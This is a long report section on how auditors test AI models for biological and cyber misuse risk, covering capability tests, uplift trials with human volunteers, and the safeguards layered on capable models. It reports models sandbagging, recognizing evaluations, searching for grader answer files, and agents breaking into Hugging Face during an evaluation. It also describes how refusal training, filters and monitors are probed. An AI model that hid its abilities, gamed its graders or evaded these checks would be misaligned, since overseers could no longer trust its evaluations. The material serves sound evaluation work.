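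Some biosecurity specialists think all this matters less than it seems, because they see hands-on skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory as the main obstacles, and no written test measures either. Ho and Berg consider this a fair criticism of the tests but doubt that hands-on skill matters as much as the skeptics believe. They concluded that Anthropic was largely justified in adding protections in May 2025, even though the evidence that its model could help an amateur was weak.

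Comparing companies is also difficult. As of June 2025, Ho and Berg knew of no published biological evaluations from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* has since included a section on the Virology Capabilities Test. In October 2026, GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that developers still use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, and that they pay less consistent attention to the model versions they offer to selected users through "trusted access" programs.

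### Failing for the wrong reasons

A model can fail a test of an ability it has, sometimes for a trivial reason. For example, Reflection AI's testing software prompted models to answer in a format that contained a dollar sign as a placeholder. Some models copied the dollar sign, and the grading program treated their answers as missing. Reflection AI noticed and corrected this, but a less careful tester could have reported the missing answers as a lack of knowledge.

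Refusals are a more serious problem. On three of the four tests in the table, Reflection AI marked a refusal as a wrong answer, and *LLM Novice Uplift* also scored refusals as zero on one of its tests. This is reasonable for measuring what an ordinary user would get, but it is a mistake when trying to show that a model lacks a capability, because the low score may reflect only what the model has learned to decline. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored zero on one set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI trained a version to stop refusing and to use a web browser well, the model beat the expert baseline of about 20%.

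It is harder to know whether a model that tries to answer is doing its best. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied this by deliberately training models to hide abilities. The training examples paired prompts containing a password with good answers, and prompts without it with answers in the style of a much weaker model. The trained models then performed well when given the password and badly otherwise.

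The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, training on a single good worked example often recovered most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password.

The researchers recovered hidden abilities less reliably when they had no good examples. Training on answers from a mediocre model left performance well below the hidden level, however many answers they used. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's correct answers during training, recovered most of the ability to write and criticize code. It worked less well for mathematics, because the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

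An auditor of weapons risks may lack good worked examples of a dangerous task. Such examples could themselves be dangerous or secret, and no human can write them for a task that the model does better than people. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that abilities hidden by a password may be easier to recover than those hidden naturally. In a small experiment, models that had the password lock from the start of their training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models that got it afterwards.

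### Models that recognize a test

Greenblatt and colleagues compare one kind of hidden ability to the case of Volkswagen's diesel cars, which produced lower emissions during official tests than on the road. Engineers programmed that deception, but auditors also worry about AI models sandbagging when nobody intended it.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), from a team led by the UK AI Security Institute, describes a contest in which one group of researchers trained five models, some of which underperformed on purpose ("sandbagged") under certain conditions. A second group could not reliably identify those models. Examining the models' answers failed because the sandbagging models imitated a weaker model convincingly. Methods based on the models' internal signals were more promising, but behaviors the first group had trained into the models could make the results misleading.

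Training again worked best, and one correct worked example was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full performance. But similar training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a sudden improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding an ability. This ambiguity hardly matters when an auditor is deciding whether a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the model shows the ability after a small amount of training, the auditor should use the higher score, whether the ability was hidden or new.

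Models can often distinguish tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts of tests and of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Anthropic now reports investigating evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6.

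Awareness of a test may raise a model's score instead of lowering it. When Reflection AI read the records of its agent tasks, it found several models speculating about how the grader worked. One model, Beam, searched the computer for files with names suggesting rubrics or expected answers. It found nothing useful, but if it had found the answers, its score would have been too high. The models that did best on the DNA design problems included one that searched a good deal and one that hardly mentioned grading.

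A more extreme case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, a consultant's commentary, describes another OpenAI experiment in which changing the stated objective of a safety test altered a model's success rate, and puts the possible change at 74 percentage points.

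An auditor who sees only the final scores can't tell whether the model recognized the test or deliberately underperformed, which is called sandbagging. Reading the model's reasoning and the record of its actions can reveal some of this, though a model could recognize a test without mentioning it. Sandbagging is also harder to hide on tasks where partial progress is visible, because the model has to fail at a believable point.

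### Training an open-weight model to do its worst

OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b by doing to it what the company thought a capable attacker would do. The study shows how much effort it can take to conclude that a model lacks a capability.

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain an existing model but not build one from scratch. They first rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests until it refused almost none, which did not harm its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology, using a web browser and specialist questions. Because the model was worst at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, they had o3 insert errors into existing protocols and trained the model to find them.

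The training substantially raised many biology scores, but the model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in protocols. It beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's own biology tests, by a single point. SecureBio ran four outside tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and found that the trained model performed about as well as o3 on average.

In cybersecurity, training on 264 practice puzzles barely helped, and none of the other techniques the researchers tried improved scores by more than four percentage points. On the cyber ranges, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker working privately on copied software might be able to make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a live network would probably attract attention.

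Many of the failures occurred because the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or abandoned promising approaches too early, problems that had little to do with cybersecurity. A developer can reasonably say that such a model could not carry out a complex attack alone. But better software around the model might fix some of these faults, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used only simple tools and fairly small training datasets.

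The biological conclusion also relies heavily on a comparison with o3. OpenAI had classified o3 as below its "High" threshold, so gpt-oss, which was generally no better, would be below it too. Yet o3 had outscored 94% of virologists. If OpenAI underestimated o3, it underestimated gpt-oss as well. METR could not check this step without seeing OpenAI's thresholds.

### When the comparison is with other open models

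OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds a second argument, that another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most biology tests. If attackers can get equally good help elsewhere, the new release adds little risk. This argument is about marginal risk, so it can hold even for a very capable model.

Reflection AI used this kind of argument for Beam. It rated the model's biological risk "Limited", which under the company's framework means the model does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. Beam beat the expert reference on all four question sets and had the top score on the test about human pathogens. Both results are consistent with the rating because other open models scored about as well.

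The marginal argument helps auditors because it needs only a comparison, and testers can run the same questions on every model. But the comparison is fair only if the testers try equally hard with each one. Wallace and colleagues gave their extra training only to gpt-oss, which probably made the other models look weaker than they were. That error was cautious because it made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. A developer that tuned its competitors' models and tested its own as released could make almost any release look harmless.

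Wallace and colleagues also warn that many small increases could add up to a dangerous level. Reflection AI's comparison group illustrates this concern because it includes gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI said in 2025 might add a small amount of biological capability. Beam now looks ordinary partly because it is compared with that model.

### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a developer can keep a model ignorant of dangerous biology by removing text about it before training begins.

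Their filter works in two stages. A program first searches each document for terms from a list of biological keywords. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and are kept. A small AI classifier then selects which of the rest to remove. Both stages together took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword check flagged.

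Researchers trained several models from scratch, some on filtered text and some on the original text. The models trained on filtered text did as well as the others on general knowledge but much worse on questions about dangerous biology. On the biology questions, they did no better than chance when they could not see a list of answers to choose from.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps, but the filtered models still resisted relearning it. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after a model has learned the material, usually fail within a few hundred steps. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text also undid one of those safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models.

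The password-locked models, by contrast, often recovered their abilities after a single example. If a little training brings out an ability, the model probably already had it, whereas an ability that doesn't appear even after a lot of training was probably missing. An auditor could treat the amount of training required as evidence, but not proof, because a capable model may also learn something new quickly.

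Filtering a model's training data has a serious weakness. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Adding a second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, helped. But no combination of defenses they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right text could read it without a model, so the model may add little help. This argument is more convincing for a simple fact than for a difficult paper, which a beginner might need the model to explain and apply.

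The experiment was also limited to models with 6.9 billion parameters, compared with about 500 billion for Beam, and to tests of factual knowledge rather than the ability to plan or troubleshoot. A larger model might work out some of the missing material from general biology. The researchers' retraining attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and a well-funded attacker could use far more computing power.

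Partial filtering of training data may achieve little. OpenAI removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biological sources. It found that the model performed about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had not had the same reduction. When a developer says it filtered the training data, an auditor therefore needs to know how much the developer removed and whether the resulting model lacks the knowledge.

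### The access and effort behind a negative result

To report that a model lacks a dangerous ability, an auditor needs, at a minimum, a version of it that does not refuse. Testing the public version shows only what people can get without removing or evading the safeguards. The auditor also has to give the model suitable tools and several attempts, and train it on good worked examples where they exist. That training requires either the model's parameters or a developer willing to do it, and the Illinois Act mentions neither.

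The effort a test needs depends on which attackers the claim covers. If it covers hostile governments, even OpenAI's worst-case training may have been too little. A small research group could repeat O'Brien and colleagues' 17-hour attack, but few auditors could repeat OpenAI's training. Most would have to inspect the developer's methods and results, as METR did. Such a review can be good evidence if the auditor sees the training data, the failed attempts and the thresholds.

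Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have the same access as a company's employees. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model shortly before release is insufficient, partly because models may recognize the tests and partly because risks can arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Apollo is mainly concerned with loss of control rather than misuse, and it is an interested party, since it has been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator itself. Abdullahi's *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic has given METR researchers this kind of access.

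Others doubt that access solves the problem. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the objection in its title. An evaluator with an employee's login can still choose weak tests or too few of them. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators while questions remained about the science and the evaluators' independence. An evaluator who works inside a company every day may also find it harder to criticize that company.

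Auditors could answer part of this objection by publishing how well their methods did on positive controls, which are models known to have hidden abilities. Readers would have some basis for judging a negative result if they knew the auditor had found nine out of ten hidden abilities. An auditor who had found only three out of ten should not report a negative result.

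## Trials that measure how much a model helps people

Capability tests leave out the person who would use the model. In an uplift trial, researchers measure the model and its user together.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit volunteers and randomly assign them to two groups. One group works with the model and the internet, and the control group has only ordinary tools such as search engines and videos. Random assignment matters because the more skilled volunteers might otherwise all choose the model, making it impossible to separate their skill from the model's help. Experts grade the work without knowing which group produced it, so their opinions about AI cannot affect the marks. The difference between the groups' results is an estimate of the uplift.

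Volunteers always know which group they are in, because there is no placebo for an AI model. This may make those with the model more confident and lead those without it to give up sooner.

Trials come closer than any other evidence to showing whether a developer's work would "materially contribute" to a disaster, the wording used in the Illinois Act and the FRONTIER Act. To judge a contribution, an auditor has to know what would have happened without it, and the control group provides an estimate. Both texts exclude information that people can get without a foundation model, and the comparison fits this exclusion because researchers usually block AI tools in the control group. But neither text specifies how large a contribution has to be to count as material, and a trial can't determine that.

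### Trials of written plans

In the early trials, people wrote plans but did not carry them out. In a study from January 2024, the research organization RAND had 36 people work in teams of three for up to seven weeks, playing attackers planning a biological attack. Some teams had one of two AI models as well as the internet, and the others had only the internet. Experts scored the plans and found no significant difference between the teams with a model and those without. Teams with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored slightly higher. The models had their safeguards on and often refused requests, so the results are weak evidence of what the models could have done without safeguards.

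OpenAI published a larger trial the same month, with 50 biologists who had PhDs and 50 students. Half of each group used GPT-4 along with the internet. On a ten-point scale, the biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 higher for completeness than those without it. The students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 and 0.41 points higher. None of these differences was statistically significant.

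By 2025, Anthropic was using such trials to help decide which protections a new model needed. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

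*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that Anthropic's trials found notable uplift. In its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic concluded from these trials and other tests that it could not rule out the model giving enough help to require stronger protections.

Groups this small can reveal a large effect but will often miss a moderate one, so Anthropic would have learned little if it had found no significant difference. With nine people in each group, a difference must be at least about 1.4 times the standard deviation (a measure of how much scores vary within a group) for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

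Few companies had run even a trial of this size. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute looked for uplift trials at seven developers and listed one only for Anthropic. It listed none for OpenAI, despite the company's 2024 study.

### Novices in a real laboratory

A written plan is useful only to someone who can carry it out. To test that, the research group Active Site put 153 novices in a working laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

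The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could use all the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous biology. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models before learning which group they were in.

Participants used safe materials to work through five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They got goals but no instructions, and had to choose what they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The researchers blocked email and messaging so that participants couldn't ask other people for help. Participants submitted samples under coded names, and couriers mixed samples from the two groups before anyone graded them.

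The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was whether a person completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

Other measures favored the models. People who used them had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with the models and 55% without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 80% and 63%, a significant difference. Model users also finished that task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, model users had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

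An auditor should give these results less weight than the main one. Researchers who examine many measures will usually find some that look impressive by chance, and people who keep attending may differ from those who drop out. Still, a model that helps more beginners through the early steps could matter if they had more than eight weeks.

### How much uplift the null result leaves possible

Hong and colleagues expressed the main result as a risk ratio, which is the success rate with the models divided by the rate without them. The ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

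If 66 of every 1,000 novices would succeed with only the internet, which was the control group's rate, the interval implies that between 16 and about 170 would succeed with access to the models. The result is therefore compatible with the models badly misleading novices or more than doubling the number who succeed.

The same counts give a difference of about −1 percentage point, with an interval from roughly −10 to +7 points. The trial is therefore inconclusive under equivalence testing with a margin of 5 points.

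The interval is wide because only nine people in the whole trial completed the core tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because success was so rare, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. (The main result has the same upper limit by coincidence.) They chose this analysis after the trial, and it depends on assumptions about how the tasks resemble each other.

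Both analyses rule out a very large effect on the average novice, such as a fivefold increase. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift.

Ruling out a moderate effect would take a much larger trial. Suppose the models make no difference, and an auditor wants to rule out a 50% increase in the success rate. At the control group's success rate, the trial would need about 660 people in each group, more than eight times as many as in Active Site's trial. If the task were so hard that only 1% of novices succeeded unaided, it would need about 4,600 in each group. Researchers can therefore learn less from a trial they can afford as the task gets closer to the difficulty of making a real weapon.

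### Novices at a computer

AI models looked much more helpful in a study of computer-based tasks than in the laboratory trial. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio and elsewhere gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Both studies used models from the same generation.

Ten of the novices came from fields such as English and philosophy. They answered written questions from six of the task sets over two months, alternating between using the models and working without them. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one long task, either with the models or without them.

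Accuracy rose from about 5% without the models to just over 17% with them, an increase of about 3.4-fold, which is a very large effect. The reported 4.16-fold improvement (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is larger because it is a ratio of odds. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so they grow faster than accuracy does.

The table lists some of these results alongside those from the laboratory. The figures for computer tasks are average scores, and those for laboratory tasks are the share of people who succeeded.

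| Task | Novices with internet only | Novices with AI models | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5% | 28% | 22% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10% | 41% | 31% |
| Programming task in DNA design | 17% | 78% | Not reported |
| Long virology design task | 58% | 53% | Not reported |
| Laboratory: growing cells | 55% | 69% | Not tested |
| Laboratory: all three core tasks | 7% | 5% | Not tested |

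The models helped on all of the eight sets except the long virology task. The researchers had given everyone the published paper behind that task, and they suspect this removed most of the models' advantage, because finding the right paper would otherwise have been the hard part. Two other problems may also have contributed: the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions, and the models sometimes refused to help. Still, the result suggests that measured uplift can depend heavily on what the control group starts with.

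The design also has weaknesses. Ten people produced the results on six of the eight task sets, and ten others might have used the models better or worse. The original ten also alternated between conditions in a fixed pattern, so access to a model was not randomly assigned for each question.

### Why the results differ

On a written test, a novice can copy the model's answer. The models alone often did better than the novices who used them. On one set of laboratory questions, the best model scored 61% by itself, while novices with access to several models scored 42%. In a laboratory, however, a novice has to turn the model's advice into physical actions, notice when something looks wrong and decide what to ask next.

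One explanation for the laboratory result is that the novices lacked tacit knowledge. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching somebody perform a technique teaches more than reading about it. But researchers had expected growing cells to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, and more than half the control group learned to do it without a teacher or an AI model. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is poor protection.

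Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the Active Site trial. They focused on a task that required participants to choose the right materials before doing any hands-on work, which a good model should be able to help with. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 77 model users as requesting the correct materials. Only 12 of them finished the task, which suggested that the hands-on work was the problem.

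But many of the 56 had requested several sets of materials and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 29 had a plan that could have worked. Twelve people succeeded, which is 41% of those 29 and 21% of the original 56. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' mistakes explain part of the low success rate, but point out that nobody can know whether the others would have succeeded with better advice. People who recognized the bad advice may also have been more careful in the laboratory, in which case 41% is too high an estimate for everyone else.

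The reason for the null result matters to an auditor because models' advice can improve quickly. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025, and that they cope better with badly written questions. The null result might hold for several generations of models if participants were held back mainly by poor manual skill, but it may already be out of date if the main obstacle was bad advice.

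Participants may also have failed to get the best performance from the models. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded a photograph, even though the models could have checked one for signs of trouble. Over the eight weeks, model users came to think the models were less helpful, while the control group became more convinced that a model would have helped them. Hong and colleagues found no evidence that heavier users did better at growing cells, though more skilful use might have helped.

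A trial with novices can't show how much a model would help a trained biologist. A biologist can spot a wrong answer and ask for a better one, while a novice may spend a week following it.

### Trials with experts and newer models

Anthropic has since run trials with scientists, though on paper rather than in a laboratory. In April 2026, it reported a trial of Claude Mythos Preview in which biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for producing a difficult virus. Six used only the internet, ten also used Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve used a version of Mythos Preview without safeguards. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the whole procedure fail.

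Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those written with Opus 4.6. They were also significantly better than the control group's protocols. But none was complete, and the best had two critical failures. Anthropic had set its threshold for concern at an average below 1.8.

These numbers support the claims that the model improves plans and that the plans would still fail. The second claim depends on how easily someone could repair the remaining mistakes, which the trial did not test. The comparison between models is also inexact. In an earlier trial, biologists using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than the group using Opus 4.6. They had four days to use their 16 hours, while the later groups had three. With around ten people in each group, chance could easily account for the rest of the difference.

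Anthropic also described a second "uplift trial" of Mythos Preview, in which ten biologists tried to plan a biological catastrophe with the model's help. Expert graders judged that none of the plans was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. The trial had no control group, so the graders had to estimate the model's contribution from the finished plans.

In June 2026, Anthropic compared seven chemists who had Claude Mythos 5 with three who had only the internet, and reported significant uplift. But with only three people in the control group, one unusually good or bad chemist would make up a third of the evidence about what people can do without the model.

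In a trial of Mythos 5, six biologists each worked with a specialist in using AI on a harmless exercise about protecting crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists were experts in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three teams with a general microbiologist beat all three teams with a plant disease expert. Graders estimated that the work would normally have taken an average of 72.5 working days, and the teams did it in 16 hours.

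All six teams had the model, so the exercise did not measure uplift directly. But it did test whether generalists with the model could match specialists. This is relevant to Anthropic's threat model for novel weapons, in which a group lacks a world-leading specialist. The exercise also paired every biologist with an expert user of AI, which made weak elicitation much less of a problem.

By September 2026, Anthropic reported no internet-only control group in the results of its human trials of Claude Mythos 5.1. It repeated the crop exercise with five teams. This time the specialists scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion said the task would have been impossible without the model. Their opinions are useful evidence, but people often misjudge how they would have done without help. In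 the laboratory trial, the two groups' opinions on whether models help shifted in opposite directions.

In a published outside review, MCNAIR noted that Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos 5.1 rests mostly on the model's failure to show good judgment and high-level creativity in exercises with people. Those exercises can expose weaknesses that no question set would reveal, but without a control group, an auditor must rely on experts' impressions of how much the model helped.

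### What limits a trial's use in an audit

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to a researcher who helped run it (METR, 2026). The researcher argues that skilled organizers are harder to find than money, noting that the biology test LAB-Bench cost an estimated $2.9 million. Organizers have to design safe tasks, obtain ethical approval, recruit volunteers who will come to a laboratory for eight weeks, and keep the two groups apart.

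Time is a worse problem, because companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Companies released four new frontier models during the eight weeks of the laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session. By then, most of the models they had tested were out of date. An auditor who has to report every six months under the FRONTIER Act could not wait for a new trial like this each time.

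Stand-in tasks also leave out parts of the real work. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, let people do the tasks separately, and simplified some of them. A real attacker would have to find equipment, buy supplies without attracting attention, and combine all the steps. A model might help more or less with those parts than with the tasks in the trial, so the trial could underestimate or overestimate uplift.

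Trials with experts are even harder to run. Few specialists work in the relevant fields, they are expensive to hire, and many would not want to spend weeks on a mock weapons project. Success is also hard to define. Graders can measure what a novice produces by following a known procedure, but they have no correct answer to compare a novel weapon with, and testing one accurately would itself be dangerous.

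An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. In the village baking contest, suppose the model is no use to 99 beginners in 100 but raises the hundredth beginner's chance of making the winning wedding cake from zero to 90%, perhaps because she is unusually patient and checks everything it tells her. The average chance of success would rise by less than one percentage point. If 77 beginners used the model in a trial, there would be a 46% chance that none of them was like her.

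Anyone planning a mass-casualty attack may be more persistent or better at using AI than a typical student volunteer. Hong and colleagues compared participants by reasoning ability, experience in biology and experience with AI, and found no group that the models helped more. But they could check this only for the task of growing cells, because too few people succeeded at the harder tasks. They warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

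An auditor can partly address this by choosing participants who resemble the attacker in the threat model and by giving them expert help with using the AI. The auditor could also report the best performances along with the average. One outstanding result in the group that used the model is weak evidence that the model helped, since the same person might have done as well without it, but it does show the auditor what to investigate next.

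### The case for trials as the best evidence

Despite these problems, METR's post calls randomized trials "first among equals" as a source of evidence on misuse, mainly because they can correct people's expectations. Before the laboratory results, models were beating virologists on written tests, and most experts and forecasters expected a much larger effect on novices than the trial found. Several people then lowered their estimates of the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that forecasters' estimates also moved closer together after they saw the results and each other's predictions.

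The trial also gave later researchers a baseline estimate of how many novices could do this work with only the internet, which experts had disagreed about. Auditors can use that estimate to judge whether a rise of, for example, 15 percentage points would be alarming.

A good argument against ranking trials above other evidence is that a small or badly run trial can look more rigorous than it is. A developer could cite "no significant uplift" from a study that had little chance of finding any. Registering the plan in advance helps because readers can see what the researchers intended to measure. Active Site did this, although it lowered one success threshold after the trial ended, before anyone knew which results belonged to which group. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

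GovAI recommends that developers report biological uplift in a standard format, which would make weak trials easier to recognize. An auditor would want at least the number of people in each group and the uncertainty interval around the result.

Trials may be most useful for checking cheaper tests. METR proposes running a large trial of several models about twice a year, and using question sets and agent tasks for the releases in between. An auditor could have more confidence in a test if people had more success in the laboratory with models that scored higher on it. Otherwise, the test would need replacing. The UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026) announced a grant for research into this relationship.

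The proposal assumes that a company can tighten a model's safeguards if the next trial produces worrying results. The developer of an open-weight model would need the results before releasing it.

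## Tests of the safeguards on a capable model

A developer that can't show its model is incapable of giving dangerous help can still argue that its safeguards will keep users from getting that help. An auditor then has to find out how much work it takes to defeat those safeguards.

### From "the model cannot" to "users cannot get it to"

Anthropic made this change in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with protections it called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic had to add these protections if a model reached a threshold for dangerous capability, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the protections aim to make models harder to use for catastrophic harm and to stop people from stealing the weights, the numerical parameters that make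 up a model.

In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, the company's Jared Kaplan described the worry that the model might help a novice terrorist, someone like the Oklahoma City bomber Timothy McVeigh, make a far more destructive weapon than he otherwise could. Kaplan said Anthropic could not rule this out, but he did not claim to know that the model was this dangerous.

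OpenAI took a similar precaution that summer. It treated ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser and run code, as having "High" biological and chemical capability, and then did the same with GPT-5.

A company that adds protections as a precaution doesn't have to determine whether its model has crossed a threshold, which its tests can't settle. It also has less reason to keep investigating. Anthropic now says that once the right protections are in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold. That is a sensible use of its staff, but an auditor who wants to estimate the remaining risk still needs to know how much harm the model could do if the protections failed.

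### What the latest system cards claim

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its tests and risks. In its cards from September 2026, Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that the company had set as a notable result. Anthropic rates the risk with safeguards in place as "low, but still not negligible".

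Anthropic still claims that its models cannot help develop novel weapons, including Mythos 5.2, which it released in November. Part of the evidence is an exercise in which biologists and other scientists worked with the model, and graders rated none of the resulting reports above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the conclusion but asks what score would have changed it. Anthropic did not rely on this claim alone for Mythos 5.1. It also restricted access to some of the model's more advanced biological abilities.

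OpenAI no longer claims that its models lack dangerous cybersecurity capabilities. GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, is its first model to reach the "Critical" level in this area. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

Anthropic puts Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two cyber tiers because it has not seen the model develop new offensive methods. But with its safeguards off, the model turned known crashes in part of the Firefox browser into working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts. The test left out some of the browser's usual defenses. The two companies' ratings can't be compared directly because their thresholds differ. An auditor who read only the labels might conclude that Astra was much more dangerous than Mythos,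 when the different thresholds may be the only reason the labels differ.

### The layers and how to test them

Developers combine several safeguards so that an attacker who gets past one still has to deal with the others.

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline dangerous requests. An auditor should test these refusals with the other safeguards switched off, because filters can block requests that the model would have answered. Without its production filters, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in Anthropic's comparison, although it was also the most helpful with legitimate security work. A company might reasonably accept that tradeoff, but it would then rely more on its filters to prevent misuse.

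Filters check what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic's cyber filters work in two stages. A small detector reads the model's internal signals in every conversation and sends any conversation that looks related to hacking to a separate AI model, which examines it. The system then combines both results to decide whether to block.

An auditor would test a filter's coverage, meaning how many plainly harmful requests it catches, and its robustness against attempts to get around it. Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, got the maximum score on Anthropic's coverage test. To test robustness, Anthropic lets an AI attacker make up to 400 calls to the protected model. The attacker learns when the filters block it and can go back and try something else, and a program checks whether it reached its goal. But Anthropic also trained the filters on attacks from its own automated testers,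 so an outside auditor should bring different ones. The auditor also needs to confirm that the filters are running, since Anthropic's biological filters missed contractors' chats for eleven months.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most of the company's applications send flagged cyber requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. In cybersecurity, this greatly reduces the capability available to users, and Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gave attackers no more help than Opus 4.8. The reduction is smaller in biology, where Opus 5 scored 0.55 on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 0.58 for Mythos 5.1. Protection there therefore depends on how Opus 5's own safeguards handle the request.

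Monitoring looks for misuse after the fact, often by finding patterns across many conversations. An auditor could plant test conversations, then measure how many the monitors found and how long they took. Monitors need records to search, and Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days by default. Some business customers can use Fable 5.2 without data retention until a new system that monitors use inside their own infrastructure is ready. The auditor would have to find out how many customers have this exemption and what Anthropic can still see of their use.

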